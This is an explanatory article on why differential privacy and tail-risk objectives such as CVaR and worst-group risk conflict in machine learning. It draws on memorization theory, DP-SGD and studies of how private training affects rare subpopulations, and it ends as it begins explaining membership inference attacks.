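# Why privacy and tail-risk protection interact in machine learning

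## What do a privacy guarantee and a tail objective each ask of a model?

A machine learning model learns from a set of records, each usually holding one person's data. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, until its average error on those records is small. Developers sometimes add two requirements. Differential privacy (DP) is a mathematical limit on how much any one record can change the result of a computation, so someone who studies a trained model learns little about whether it was trained on a given person's data. A tail objective is a training goal that measures how a model does in its worst cases instead of on average, so a few very bad errors matter even when the average is good. A hospital that trains a diagnostic model has reason to want both, since its records are sensitive and the model is most likely to fail patients with unusual conditions.

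A privacy guarantee and a tail objective impose conflicting requirements on how a model treats the same records. Explaining the conflict takes some definitions, starting with tail objectives because they are easier.

### From the average to the tail

A loss is a number that measures the model's error on one record, with higher numbers for worse errors. Take ten invented losses on a scale from 0 to 1:

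0.02, 0.03, 0.04, 0.05, 0.05, 0.06, 0.07, 0.08, 0.70, 0.90

The mean loss is 0.20. Standard training, or empirical risk minimization, minimizes the mean loss, so it does not distinguish this model from one with a loss of 0.20 for everyone. Yet eight people here have losses below 0.1 and two have losses of 0.7 or more. The maximum loss, 0.90, exposes the problem, but it depends on a single record, which might be a labelling mistake.

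Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) is the average loss over the worst τ fraction of cases, where τ is the tail mass. At τ = 0.2, the worst fifth of these ten records is the last two, so CVaR is (0.70 + 0.90) / 2 = 0.80. CVaR ranges from the mean at τ = 1 to the maximum of this sample at τ = 0.1.

The measure comes from finance, where Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, used it to choose portfolios with a low risk of large losses. One practical difficulty is that averaging the tail seems to require knowing where the tail begins, and that threshold moves every time the portfolio (or the model) changes. Their variational formula finds the threshold and the average together:

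CVaR_τ(L) = min over η of { η + (1/τ) · E[(L − η)₊] }

Here L is the loss, E is the average over cases, and (x)₊ is x when x is positive and zero otherwise. For the ten losses at τ = 0.2, the expression in braces is η plus half the sum of all excesses over η. It is 1.00 at η = 0 and 0.08 + (0.62 + 0.82) / 2 = 0.80 at η = 0.08. It stays at 0.80 until η = 0.70, then rises to 0.90 at η = 0.90. The minimum is the CVaR, and a minimizing η separates the tail from the other losses. A learner can optimize the model's parameters and η together. If the loss is convex in the parameters, the joint problem is also convex, so any local minimum is also a global one.

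CVaR also has a dual form, which matters more for privacy:

CVaR_τ = max over weights q of (1/n) · Σ qᵢℓᵢ, subject to 0 ≤ qᵢ ≤ 1/τ and an average weight of 1

The ordinary mean gives every record weight 1. In the dual form of the tail objective, the weights are chosen to make the average loss as large as possible, with the same total weight and no record's weight above 1/τ. With ten records and τ = 0.2, the total weight is 10 and the cap is 5, so the two worst records get weight 5 each and the rest get 0. Each of those two records then has half the total weight instead of a tenth.

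### Worst groups and shifted data

Unlike CVaR, worst-group risk requires information about who the records belong to. The developer names a set of groups in advance, such as age bands or dialects, and the risk is the highest average loss among them.

R(θ) = max over groups g of E[ℓ(θ; z)], for records z from group g

Suppose the last four of the ten records form one group and the first six another. The group averages are 0.44 and 0.04, so the worst-group risk is 0.44. If we instead divide the same records into two groups of five with one bad case in each, the worst-group risk can drop to 0.22, barely above the mean. The worst-group risk therefore depends heavily on how the groups are chosen. CVaR doesn't require choosing groups, but nobody knows beforehand which records will be in its tail, and those records change with the model.

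Zhou and Bassily (2024), in *Differentially Private Worst-group Risk Minimization*, also write worst-group risk as a contest with an adversary, who here distributes weight over the groups. The adversary does best by putting all of it on the group with the highest loss, so the value is the same as before. Both measures then turn out to be cases of distributionally robust optimization (DRO), which trains for the worst case over a set 𝒰 of data distributions:

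min over θ of max over Q in 𝒰 of E[ℓ(θ; z)], for records z drawn from Q

For CVaR, 𝒰 contains every reweighting of the data that respects the cap of 1/τ. For worst-group risk it contains every mixture of the named groups, and Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, call training on it group DRO. A further option is to let 𝒰 be all distributions within some distance ρ of the observed one. That is divergence-based DRO, and it measures distance by

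D_ψ(Q‖P) = Σ p(x) · ψ(q(x)/p(x)),

where p and q are the probabilities under P and Q, and ψ is a convex function that is zero when the two agree. Choosing ψ(t) = (t − 1)² gives the chi-square divergence, and ψ(t) = t log t − t + 1 gives the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence.

*Private Variance Reduction for Nonconvex Optimization under Distributional Uncertainty* (Xu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) studies a variant that replaces the fixed radius with a penalty on the adversary equal to λ times the divergence. With the KL divergence, each record's weight is proportional to exp(ℓᵢ/λ), so weight rises smoothly with loss and no record gets zero weight. The table compares the objectives on the ten losses.

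| Objective | Value | Weight on the 0.90 record | Weight on the 0.70 record | Weight on the other eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.20 | 10% | 10% | 80% |
| Worst-group risk (last four as a group) | 0.44 | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| KL-penalized DRO, λ = 0.25 | 0.46 | 58% | 26% | 16% |
| CVaR, τ = 0.2 | 0.80 | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Maximum | 0.90 | 100% | 0% | 0% |

### Why developers want them

Tail objectives are partly a response to unfairness. *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) starts with speech recognizers that have high overall accuracy but make many errors on minority accents. People who get poor service tend to leave, so the next round of training data contains fewer of them, and the retrained model may serve the rest of the group even worse. Online services often don't know their users' demographic groups, so the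 paper uses DRO over a chi-square ball, which requires only a lower bound on the smallest group's share of the data.

This can work without labels because CVaR is the highest weighted average loss possible when no one's weight exceeds 1/τ. Shifting all the weight onto a group that makes up a share α of the data gives each member a weight of 1/α, which is within that cap if α is at least τ. CVaR therefore can't be lower than the average loss of any such group, even one nobody has thought of. The bound can be loose, since the highest losses may come from people scattered across groups that do well on average. Hashimoto and colleagues consider their method unsuitable for decisions about loans, criminality or admissions.

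When the groups are known, a developer can aim for min-max group fairness, which makes the largest group error as small as possible. Developers more commonly aim for equal error rates, but Diana, Gill and colleagues (2020) object in *Minimax Group Fairness* that a model can reach equality by doing worse on the easier groups. If the best achievable error on the hardest group is 20%, and another group could have 10%, equality requires raising the second group's error to 20%, which benefits nobody. They find this especially hard to defend in settings such as predicting which children are at risk of harm at home, where most of the people concerned are already disadvantaged.

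The other motive is reliability when the data change. Sagawa and colleagues give the example of a model trained to classify whether two sentences contradict each other. In the usual training data, words like "never" appear mostly in contradictory pairs, so a model can score well by detecting negation but fail on contradictions without it. Its average accuracy holds only while such contradictions stay rare. A low worst-group loss gives more assurance because the average loss over any mixture of the groups cannot exceed the worst group's average loss.

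### What differential privacy guarantees

An exact average can reveal one person's data. Anyone who knows nine of the ten losses above and the exact mean can work out the tenth. *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy* (Dwork and Roth, 2014) describes a similar attack using two counts from a medical database: how many people have the sickle cell trait, and how many people not named Mr. X have it. Subtracting the second from the first shows whether Mr. X has the trait. Removing names from the records doesn't solve this kind of problem either, because a few ordinary facts, such as a postcode, a date of birth and a sex, can be enough to identify one person.

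DP deals with such attacks by making the output random and then limiting how far its probabilities may depend on any one record. An algorithm A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and every set E of possible outputs,

Pr[A(D) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(D′) ∈ E] + δ.

A smaller ε means stronger privacy. At ε = 0.1, one record can raise the probability of an output by a factor of at most 1.11, and at ε = 1 by at most 2.72. The allowance δ, normally tiny, covers rare outputs whose probability rises by more than this factor. When δ = 0, the guarantee is called pure DP. In model training, the output is the trained model. The bound holds whatever else an attacker knows, including every other record in the dataset.

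Differential privacy (DP) still allows people to learn things about a population. Dwork and Roth give the example of a study showing that smoking causes cancer. A smoker's insurance premium may go up, but it would have gone up in the same way had that smoker stayed out of the study, so DP does not count this as a breach. They also stress that DP is a definition, not an algorithm. Many algorithms can satisfy it for the same task and the same ε, and some are far more accurate than others. This can confuse buyers. Large technology companies and the US Census Bureau have deployed DP, and NIST, the US standards agency, has published guidelines for evaluating claims about it. The guidelines use the example of a software vendor who promises that re-identification will be impossible. DP does not support that promise, because it only bounds a change in probability, and how much protection that gives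 depends on ε.

How much randomness a computation needs depends on its sensitivity. For a numerical function f, Boston University's *Introduction to Differential Privacy*, a set of lecture notes, defines this as the largest possible change in f between two adjacent datasets:

Δf = max over adjacent D, D′ of ‖f(D) − f(D′)‖₁

The subscript 1 denotes the sum of the absolute changes in all coordinates. The Laplace mechanism releases f(D) plus random noise whose density at y is proportional to exp(−ε|y|/Δf). When f(D) is a single number, replacing one record to get D′ shifts the centre of the output distribution by at most Δf. A shift of that size changes the density at any point by at most a factor of e^ε, so the mechanism satisfies the definition with δ = 0.

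For the mean of ten losses between 0 and 1, one record can change the answer by up to 0.1. At ε = 1, the noise added for privacy has a standard deviation of about 0.14. If the true mean is 0.20, that makes the released figure nearly useless. With 10,000 records, the sensitivity falls to 0.0001 and the noise hardly matters, so averages over large datasets can be made private with little loss of accuracy.

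Training uses vectors with thousands or millions of coordinates, and there the Gaussian mechanism is usually better. It adds independent normal noise to each coordinate. In the form that Xu and colleagues use, for ε and δ no larger than 1, the variance is

σ² = 2 · Δ₂² · ln(1.25/δ) / ε²,

where Δ₂ is the sensitivity in ordinary Euclidean length. The price is a δ above zero. The gain comes from the measure of length: in a million dimensions, a vector of Euclidean length 1 can have absolute coordinates that add up to 1,000, and Laplace noise would have to cover the larger number.

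### What the guarantee means for several records

DP speaks about one record, but it implies a weaker bound for several, since one can get from one dataset to another by changing records one at a time. This is group privacy. In the form that Mansouri (2026), in *The Privacy Price of Tail-Risk Learning*, gives, if D and D′ differ in k records, then

Pr[A(D′) ∈ E] ≤ e^(kε) · Pr[A(D) ∈ E] + δ · (1 + e^ε + … + e^((k−1)ε)).

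Five records at ε = 0.1 can therefore change an output's probability by a factor of at most e^0.5, about 1.65, plus roughly 6.2δ. With fifty records the factor is e^5, about 148, so the bound barely limits the change.

That bound is useful to a family whose five records are in the same dataset, but it also limits what a model can learn. Suppose only five records show that a model should treat some rare condition differently, and that without them private training at ε = 0.1 would produce such a model 10% of the time. With them, it will do so at most about 16.5% of the time, ignoring δ. A better training algorithm can't avoid this limit, because it follows from the definition of differential privacy alone.

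### One step of private training

The standard way to train a neural network with DP is differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD). Ordinary stochastic gradient descent takes a small batch of records, computes the gradient of the loss (the direction in which a change of parameters raises the loss fastest) and moves the parameters a little the other way. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019), in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, write out the private version. With N records and current parameters θ, one step goes as follows:

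1. Draw a random batch, picking each record with probability b.
2. For each record i in the batch, compute the gradient gᵢ of that record's own loss.
3. Clip it: multiply gᵢ by min(1, C/‖gᵢ‖), so that its length is at most C.
4. Add up the clipped gradients and add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ = zC to every coordinate.
5. Divide by the expected batch size bN, multiply by the learning rate, and subtract the result from θ.

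Clipping, step 3, bounds sensitivity. The gradient of a neural network's loss has no natural maximum length, so without clipping, no finite amount of noise would cover every possible record. With C = 1, a gradient of length 0.5 is unchanged and one of length 8 is scaled down to length 1. Adding or removing a record then changes the sum by at most C, and the noise multiplier z determines how well the noise hides that change.

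A training run repeats this step thousands of times, and every step uses up some of the privacy budget. Accounting methods combine the steps into a final ε and δ for the whole run. Random batches lower the total because any given record is absent from most steps.

### Where the two requirements collide

In the ten-loss example, replacing one record can move the mean by at most 0.1. It can move CVaR at τ = 0.2 by as much as 0.5, because a record in the tail has five times the weight it has in the mean. Releasing the CVaR privately at the same ε therefore requires five times as much noise as releasing the mean. Mansouri observes that the records that determine CVaR are the high-loss ones, often rare or minority cases, so the requirements of privacy and robustness apply to the same observations. Mansouri also proves that private learners cannot avoid additional error tied to the factor 1/τ.

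Worst-group risk can raise the weights much further. In Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs that Sagawa and colleagues built to test group DRO, the smallest of the four groups has 56 of the 4,795 training images. Each image in that group has a weight of 1/4,795 in the overall average, but when the group has the highest average loss, the weight rises to 1/56, about 86 times as much.

In DP-SGD, the effect of a tail objective's extra weight depends on whether it is applied before or after clipping. Suppose a record has a gradient of length 1, the clipping bound is 1, and the weight is 5. If the developer applies the weight before clipping, the gradient grows to length 5 and step 3 cuts it back to 1, so the record gains no influence. If the developer applies it after clipping, the record contributes 5 to the sum, and noise calibrated to a maximum of 1 no longer gives the stated guarantee.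 Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov note more generally that DP-SGD's sensitivity bounds don't hold for oversampled or overweighted inputs. Five times the noise would restore the guarantee, but it would affect the whole update. Even without extra weights, clipping shrinks large gradients the most, which is one reason private training can reduce accuracy more for small groups than for large ones.

Classical robust statistics is easier to combine with privacy because it treats extreme observations as probable errors and discounts them, which already limits the influence of any one record. Hashimoto and colleagues point out that their form of robustness does the opposite, since a cluster of corrupted records with high losses can look just like a minority group. CVaR has the same weakness. *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk* (Mulumudi, Aminian and colleagues, 2026) proves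 that when extreme losses are common enough, a single observation can flip which model has the lowest measured CVaR, even if one model is clearly the best for the population. The probability of such a flip is small but can't be eliminated. A private learner can't simply switch models in response, because one record may change its chance of picking any given model only by the factor e^ε and the allowance δ.

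The two requirements are still logically compatible. A tail objective requires the tail records to have a large influence together, while DP limits the influence of each record separately, so both can hold if the tail contains enough records. This depends on the tail sample size nτ, the number of the n training records that fall in the tail. In the ten-loss example, it is 2. With a million records and τ = 0.01, it is 10,000, and replacing one record changes the CVaR of a loss between 0 and 1 by at most 0.0001.

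## Why do models memorize rare records, and what is lost when they cannot?

With 10,000 records in the tail, replacing one of them hardly changes the CVaR. But a model can learn from those records together only if they have something in common. The tail of a real dataset may consist of thousands of kinds of rare case with one or two records each, and learning about one kind may not help with the next. When it doesn't, the model has to learn each kind from its own one or two records, however large nτ is, and DP strictly limits how much those records can influence the model.

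Ordinary training has no such limit. Image classifiers typically get 95–100% of their training examples right but often only 50–80% of new ones, so they must be fitting many labels that they couldn't have predicted. Feldman (2019) argued in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* that on many kinds of data a model has to memorize rare records, including useless ones, to reach the best possible accuracy. The traditional view instead treats this memorization as overfitting, which developers should correct by penalizing complexity until the model no longer fits outliers and labelling mistakes.

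### Why a learner can't keep only the useful records

Feldman's model divides the data into subpopulations, such as photographs of one bird species from one angle. All members of a subpopulation have the same label. A subpopulation's frequency is its share of all cases. The frequencies are long-tailed, meaning that a few subpopulations are common and a great many are rare but together make up a large share of cases. The learner may have a rough estimate of the overall distribution of frequencies, but not of which subpopulation has which frequency.

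In a sample of n records, some subpopulations will be represented by exactly one record, which Feldman calls a singleton. A singleton may come from a subpopulation with a frequency near 1/n. About one more member will then appear in the next n records, so fitting the singleton lowers the error by about 1/n. But it may also come from a subpopulation so rare that it will almost never appear again, and one record is not enough to distinguish the two possibilities.

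In an example adapted from Feldman, the sample size n is 10,000. Half of all cases come from 5,000 uncommon subpopulations, each with a frequency of 1 in 10,000, and the other half from 50 million negligible ones, each with a frequency of 1 in 100 million. The sample will contain about 1,840 singletons from uncommon subpopulations and about 5,000 from negligible ones, so any given singleton has a 27% chance of coming from an uncommon subpopulation and being worth fitting. If the labels are correct, fitting a singleton does no harm, so the best policy is to fit all 6,840. An algorithm with access to the true frequencies could skip the 5,000 useless records and lose almost no accuracy, but an algorithm with only the sample can't tell which records those are.

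The same reasoning applies to some mislabelled records. A learner does best to fit a singleton's recorded label as long as that label is more likely to be right than any other, but a learner that does this will also fit the wrong labels. It does not need to fit a mislabelled record in a common subpopulation, because the other records there indicate the correct label.

### What it costs to leave them out

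Feldman's main theorem puts a price on each singleton that an algorithm A gets wrong:

error(A) ≥ opt + w · E[number of singletons that A gets wrong],

w = E[α²(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹] / E[α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹].

Here opt is the lowest error any algorithm could achieve, and α is the frequency of a randomly chosen subpopulation. (Feldman writes τ₁ for w, which is unrelated to the tail mass τ.) A subpopulation with frequency α appears exactly once with probability nα(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹, so w is the average frequency of a subpopulation given that it appeared once. A model that mislabels such a subpopulation will, on average, be wrong on a share w of future cases. In the basic version, each subpopulation is a single point. Feldman extends the result to realistic, varied subpopulations, provided that a model's answer on one member tends to carry over to the others.

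Feldman works this out for a Zipf distribution, a standard long-tailed pattern in which the i-th most common subpopulation has a frequency proportional to 1/i. With 50,000 subpopulations and 50,000 records, w is about 0.47/n, and about 17% of the records are singletons. If there are ten equally likely classes, an algorithm that only guesses on singletons gets 90% of them wrong, which adds about 7 percentage points of error (0.9 × 0.17 × 0.47). Even the best algorithm has an error rate near 15%, because it has to guess on the roughly 17% of future cases that belong to subpopulations missing from the sample.

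A seven-point increase in average error is moderate, but it comes entirely from about 8% of future cases, where the error rises from zero to 90%. A tail objective magnifies the increase. If the loss is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise, CVaR at τ = 0.25 is four times the error rate, so it rises from about 0.61 for the optimal algorithm to about 0.90.

The size of the loss depends on how many subpopulations have frequencies near 1/n. Feldman also proves that if there are none, not fitting singletons adds almost no error, even when the sample is full of them. *Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities* (2025) shows that memorization is also needed for mixtures of clusters in which a near-optimal learner must retain information about the data from each cluster, even if it is given the cluster memberships.

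### How differential privacy caps memorization

Fitting a record isn't always memorizing it, since the other records may be enough to predict its label. Feldman defines the memorization of record i, with input xᵢ and label yᵢ, as

mem(A, S, i) = Pr[h(xᵢ) = yᵢ when A trains h on S] − Pr[h(xᵢ) = yᵢ when A trains h on S without record i].

If a model labels a record correctly 95% of the time with the record in the training set and 15% of the time without it, memorization is 0.8. By definition, the error on a record in the training set equals the error without it minus its memorization, so a cap on memorization limits how much training on the record can reduce the error. If the model would be wrong 90% of the time without the record and memorization can't exceed 0.2, it will be wrong at least 70% of the time even after training on it.

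DP provides such a cap. If p is the probability of a correct answer with the record and q is the probability without it, DP guarantees that p ≤ e^ε · q + δ. Feldman concludes from this that memorization is at most e^ε − 1 + δ. This bound is informative at ε = 0.1, where it is about 0.11, but not at ε = 1, where it is 1.72, because memorization can't exceed 1.

A tighter ceiling comes from applying the guarantee to wrong answers as well. With δ = 0, the two conditions p ≤ e^ε · q and 1 − q ≤ e^ε · (1 − p) become

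p − q ≤ (1 − e^(−ε)) · p  and  p − q ≤ (e^ε − 1) · (1 − p).

As p grows, the left-hand limit rises and the right-hand one falls. The largest possible difference is where they meet, at p = e^ε/(e^ε + 1), and there it equals

(e^ε − 1) / (e^ε + 1).

Che, Xu and Yuan (2026), in *Memorization Is Not Extraction*, prove that this is the exact ceiling and that some private algorithms reach it. They compare training on the record with training on a random replacement, but the same derivation works for removing the record if the privacy guarantee covers removal. When δ is above zero, the ceiling becomes δ plus (1 − δ) times the same expression, which makes no practical difference for the usual tiny δ.

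At ε = 1, the ceiling is 0.46, but only a record with q = 0.27 can reach it. If the model would get a record right 10% of the time without training on it, training on it can raise that to at most 27%. This matters for singletons, whose labels are assumed to be hard to guess. With K equally likely labels, the model must give each wrong label at least e^(−ε) times the probability it would give that label if it were the recorded one. Averaged over the labels, accuracy on a singleton is therefore at most e^ε/(e^ε + K − 1). The table applies this limit to Feldman's Zipf example with ten classes and δ = 0.

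| ε | Ceiling on memorization | Highest accuracy on a singleton | Least extra error over the optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 11% | 7.2 points |
| 1 | 0.46 | 23% | 6.2 points |
| 3 | 0.91 | 69% | 2.5 points |
| 8 | 0.999 | 99.7% | 0.02 points |

At ε = 1 or below, nearly the whole loss is unavoidable, whatever the training method. At ε = 8, the formal argument no longer implies a noticeable loss on the tail with ten classes, although with 1,000 equally likely labels, accuracy on a singleton still couldn't exceed 75%. So Feldman's theorem alone can't explain poor results on rare cases at large ε, and the explanation has to involve the particular algorithm.

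The argument also implies that the loss will be uneven across groups. Feldman considers 50,000 records from one group and 10,000 from another, where each group has its own 5,000 subpopulations with Zipf frequencies. If memorization can't exceed 0.5, the extra error is about 1.5 points in the larger group and 3.5 in the smaller. Feldman's bound gives the same extra error for DP with ε = ln 6, or about 1.8. The loss also grows with the number of subpopulations in a group. A group with 50,000 records loses about 3.1 points if they are spread over 25,000 subpopulations, twice as much as with 5,000.

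### Do real networks memorize for this reason?

The theory assumes an invented distribution, so it could be correct for that distribution but not apply to real networks. In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, Feldman and Zhang (2020) tested it on three image datasets: MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-100 (small pictures in 100 classes) and ImageNet (photographs in 1,000 classes).

Measuring memorization directly would require retraining many times without each record, which comes to millions of training runs for 50,000 images. Feldman and Zhang instead trained 2,000 networks for ImageNet and 4,000 for each of the other datasets, every one on a random 70% of the data. For each image, they compared the networks that had trained on it with those that hadn't. They used the same runs to estimate influence, which is how much a training image raises accuracy on a particular test image.

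About 32% of ImageNet's training images had memorization estimates of 0.3 or more. Removing them lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 points, compared with about 2.6 for removing the same number at random. The difference is fairly small, but it contradicts the idea that memorized images are mostly junk. Images with estimates near 1 were a mix of atypical, ambiguous and mislabelled pictures, as the theory predicts.

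The influence estimates provide a sharper test of whether memorization helps because a single record represents its subpopulation. If it does, some test images should depend on one memorized training image. Feldman and Zhang looked for pairs of training and test images from the same class in which the training image had a memorization score of at least 0.25 and an influence of at least 0.15 on the test image. They found 1,641 pairs in ImageNet and 1,015 in CIFAR-100, but only 35 in MNIST, where the digits vary little and each class has many examples. The CIFAR-100 pairs involved 888 test images, almost 9% of the test set, and 774 of these depended on just one training image.

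Retraining on CIFAR-100 without the influential images lowered accuracy on the 888 test images from 72% to 45%. Overall accuracy fell by 2.5 points, nearly all of it due to those 888. So each memorized record mainly helped with a few similar cases, which is very close to what the theory describes. But some of the benefit is an artefact, because pairs with influence above 0.4, fewer than a fifth of the total, were almost always near-duplicates or photographs from the same set. A model in use wouldn't usually receive a near-copy of its training data.

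The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) reports that later work on language tasks also supported the theory. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that memorized rare examples can also help a model handle new combinations of their features, so the benefit may extend beyond near-identical cases.

*Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) seems to conflict with Feldman's claim. It measures memorization by how accurately a network can reproduce random labels attached to its training images. On CIFAR-100, this measure did not correlate with Feldman and Zhang's scores, and the paper concludes that reducing memorization and improving generalization are not directly coupled. But learning a random label can't help the network classify other images, because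 the label contains no information about them. Feldman's claim concerns real labels that are hard to predict, and a method might well suppress the learning of random labels without suppressing the learning of these.

### What private training does to rare subpopulations

None of these experiments used DP. In *How unfair is private learning?*, Sanyal, Hu and Yang (2022) adapted Feldman's model to study how a private algorithm's errors divide between common and rare subpopulations. In their model, a fixed number of majority subpopulations each have a substantial frequency, while N minority subpopulations share a total frequency p. N grows with the dataset, so each minority subpopulation has only a few records however large the dataset is. Sanyal and colleagues measure unfairness as the error on the minority subpopulations minus the overall error.

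Their key lemma applies to any subpopulation with fewer than about (ln 2)/ε records, if δ is small enough. A private algorithm mislabels such a subpopulation with probability greater than (1 − M)/3, where M is the highest probability that any label has in advance. With two equally likely labels, this lower bound is one in six. The size threshold is about seven records at ε = 0.1. At ε = 1 it is below one, so the lemma doesn't apply to any subpopulation that appears in the dataset.

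They illustrate the effect with a simple algorithm that satisfies DP with ε = 0.1. It flips each binary label with probability 0.475, then takes a majority vote within each subpopulation. A subpopulation with one record gets the wrong label 47.5% of the time, little better than a coin toss. With more than 6,000 records, the error is at most 5% because the random flips largely cancel out. If most people belong to large subpopulations, the algorithm has good overall accuracy even though it is nearly useless for people in very small ones.

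Two theorems generalize the example. The more dramatic one considers private algorithms that make no mistakes on any subpopulation with more than one record. For ε below 1.11, it gives distributions on which the overall error is under 2.5% and the minority error is at least 50 percentage points higher. However, a private algorithm cannot strictly meet the no-mistakes condition when labels are uncertain. If two records determined a label with no chance of error, relabelling both would change the probability of an answer from one to zero, which group privacy rules out.

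The other theorem allows some errors on frequent subpopulations, which makes it more realistic but weaker. It guarantees a gap of at least (1 − M)(1 − p)γ/3, where γ approaches 1 as ε falls and the minority subpopulations become more numerous relative to the data. With two equally likely labels and p = 0.2, this lower bound is at most about 13 percentage points. Sanyal and colleagues also show that the gap can shrink when privacy is extremely strict, but only because the algorithm then fails on the majority too.

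In their experiments, private training widened the gap as ε fell, as long as overall accuracy stayed high. This held for neural networks on CelebA (photographs of celebrities) and CIFAR-10 (small pictures in ten classes), and for random forests on a table of law students. On CIFAR-10, the law data and synthetic data, the gap closed again at very small ε, where the classifiers had become inaccurate for everyone.

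Sanyal and colleagues had divided the CelebA photographs into subpopulations using 11 attributes, such as hair colour. When they chose a different 11, the subpopulations were about the same sizes, but private training no longer hurt the small ones disproportionately. A subpopulation's size alone therefore doesn't determine how much private training hurts it. This fits Feldman's argument, since a model doesn't need to memorize a small subpopulation whose label follows from the rest of the data, but Sanyal and colleagues didn't test that explanation.

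Their theorems hold for every private algorithm. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Impact of Differentially Private Training on Memorization of Long-Tailed Data*, analyse DP-SGD specifically. In their model, each input combines a signal, which is a fixed pattern shared by every member of the class, with random noise whose structure differs from class to class. A network can classify an input by its signal or, where the signal is weak, by noise patterns memorized from the training records.

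The analysis covers a two-layer convolutional network that is large relative to the dataset. It assumes that the signals of different classes are perpendicular, that each batch is a sizeable fraction of the data and that the loss never reaches zero. "Long-tailed" test cases here are those whose noise aligns strongly with the weights of a network trained without privacy. This alignment measures how much a case benefits from memorization, so it differs from rarity in Feldman's sense.

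The main theorem bounds the test error by a sum of terms of the form exp(−c · R²), where c is a constant and a larger R means a better guarantee. Leaving out some detail, R is

- for all cases: (signal learned − nσ · ‖u‖ · √(2 ln(2/β))) / interference;
- for long-tailed cases: (noise pattern memorized − nσ · ‖A‖ · √(d + L²)) / interference.

Here σ is the amount of privacy noise, ‖u‖ and ‖A‖ are the strengths of the signal and the noise pattern, β is the chance that the bound fails, d is the number of input dimensions, and L is the cut-off for counting as long-tailed. Clipping reduces what the network learns in both cases. The privacy noise harms learning more in the long-tailed case because its effect there grows with √d, and d is large for images. In that case the network has to learn a faint pattern spread over many dimensions, and DP-SGD adds noise to all of them.

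However, both formulas are upper limits on the error, so a weaker guarantee for long-tailed cases doesn't prove that the error on them is higher, although Zhang and colleagues conclude that it is. The evidence has to come from their experiments, which all used ε = 8 and δ = 10⁻⁵. On synthetic data, a network trained without privacy learned signal and noise patterns to a similar extent, while DP-SGD almost eliminated the learning of noise patterns. Private networks still had close to the best possible accuracy when the signal was strong, but they did badly when it was weak, even where a non-private network did well by memorizing. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues ranked test images by how much each added to the variation within its class. Accuracy was nearly the same across the ranking without privacy, but with DP-SGD it was clearly lower for the most atypical images.

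These losses occurred at a value of ε where the general ceiling on memorization is 0.999. Part of the explanation is that this ceiling is for the most favourable algorithm the definition allows, which DP-SGD isn't. Che and colleagues also give a ceiling for Gaussian noise, which works out to about 0.6 for a single release with just enough noise for ε = 8 and δ = 10⁻⁵. If a whole run of DP-SGD behaves roughly like one such release, it can't memorize a record nearly as well as 0.999 suggests. Clipping may reduce memorization further. Some of the loss at large ε therefore comes from DP-SGD itself, and a better method might recover it.

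### When other records can predict the label

The argument that limiting memorization must reduce accuracy is weakest where it assumes that nothing else in the data reveals a singleton's label. Feldman states this assumption explicitly, and the bounds include a factor for it. If the other records are enough to get the label right 95% of the time, the model needs to memorize only the remaining 5%, and a strict cap on memorization does little harm. How predictable a label is depends on the model's representation, meaning the features it uses to describe its inputs. For example, two photographs of the same rare bird may have very different pixels but similar features in a model that can represent the shape of a beak.

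A result from Feldman and Zhang supports this objection less than it appears to, because most of the memorization happened before the stage they measured. They first trained a network on all the images and labels in CIFAR-100. They then kept its internal representation and trained only a new final layer on random subsets of the same data. Only 38 images had memorization estimates above 0.25, compared with 18,099 when they trained entire networks, and test accuracy was higher, at 75.8% instead of 72.3%. A private version of this method would have to protect the first stage too.

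Memorization also helps encoders, networks that learn to represent images, when they are trained without labels. *Memorization in Self-Supervised Learning Improves Downstream Generalization* (2024) reports that removing the images an encoder had memorized most strongly hurt its later performance more than removing random ones, both in classification and in estimating depth from a photograph.

Models trained with DP can be more accurate when their features don't depend on the private records. *Differentially Private Learning Needs Better Features (or Much More Data)* (2020) compared deep networks trained from scratch under DP with linear models on handcrafted features. At moderate privacy levels, the linear models were significantly more accurate, and the deep networks needed about ten times as much private data to overtake them. Features learned from similar public data also helped. The comparison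 measured overall accuracy, so it doesn't show how much rare cases benefited. Still, it fits the synthetic results of Zhang and colleagues, where a strong signal made memorization unnecessary.

Some information will stay unpredictable under any representation. *Scaling Laws for Fact Memorization of Large Language Models* (2024) compared language models trained from scratch on a table of facts with models first trained on other text. The earlier training made models better at inferring facts they hadn't seen, but it barely changed how well they memorized new ones. A patient's unusual reaction to a drug may follow from a pattern that a better model could learn from other patients. If it doesn't, the model can learn of the reaction only from that patient's record, and the cap on memorization applies in full.

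## Which records leak most, and does the guarantee cover them equally?

If a model predicts a patient's unusual reaction that it could have learned only from that patient's record, the prediction reveals that the record was in the training set. Membership inference attacks exploit this. An attacker who already has a record queries a trained model to try to tell whether it was trained on that record. Membership alone can be sensitive. Khalil, Blanco-Justicia and colleagues (2025), in *Membership Inference Attacks Beyond Overfitting*, give the example of a model trained on the records of patients with one disease, where membership reveals the diagnosis.

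### How an attack detects a memorized record

In the earlier example, a model labels a record correctly 95% of the time after training on it and 15% of the time otherwise. An attacker who guesses "member" whenever the model gives the right label will guess "member" for 95% of the models that trained on the record, which is the attack's true-positive rate (TPR), and for 15% of those that didn't, which is its false-positive rate (FPR). The difference, 80 percentage points, equals the record's memorization. For a typical record with rates of 99% and 98%, the same attack is nearly useless.

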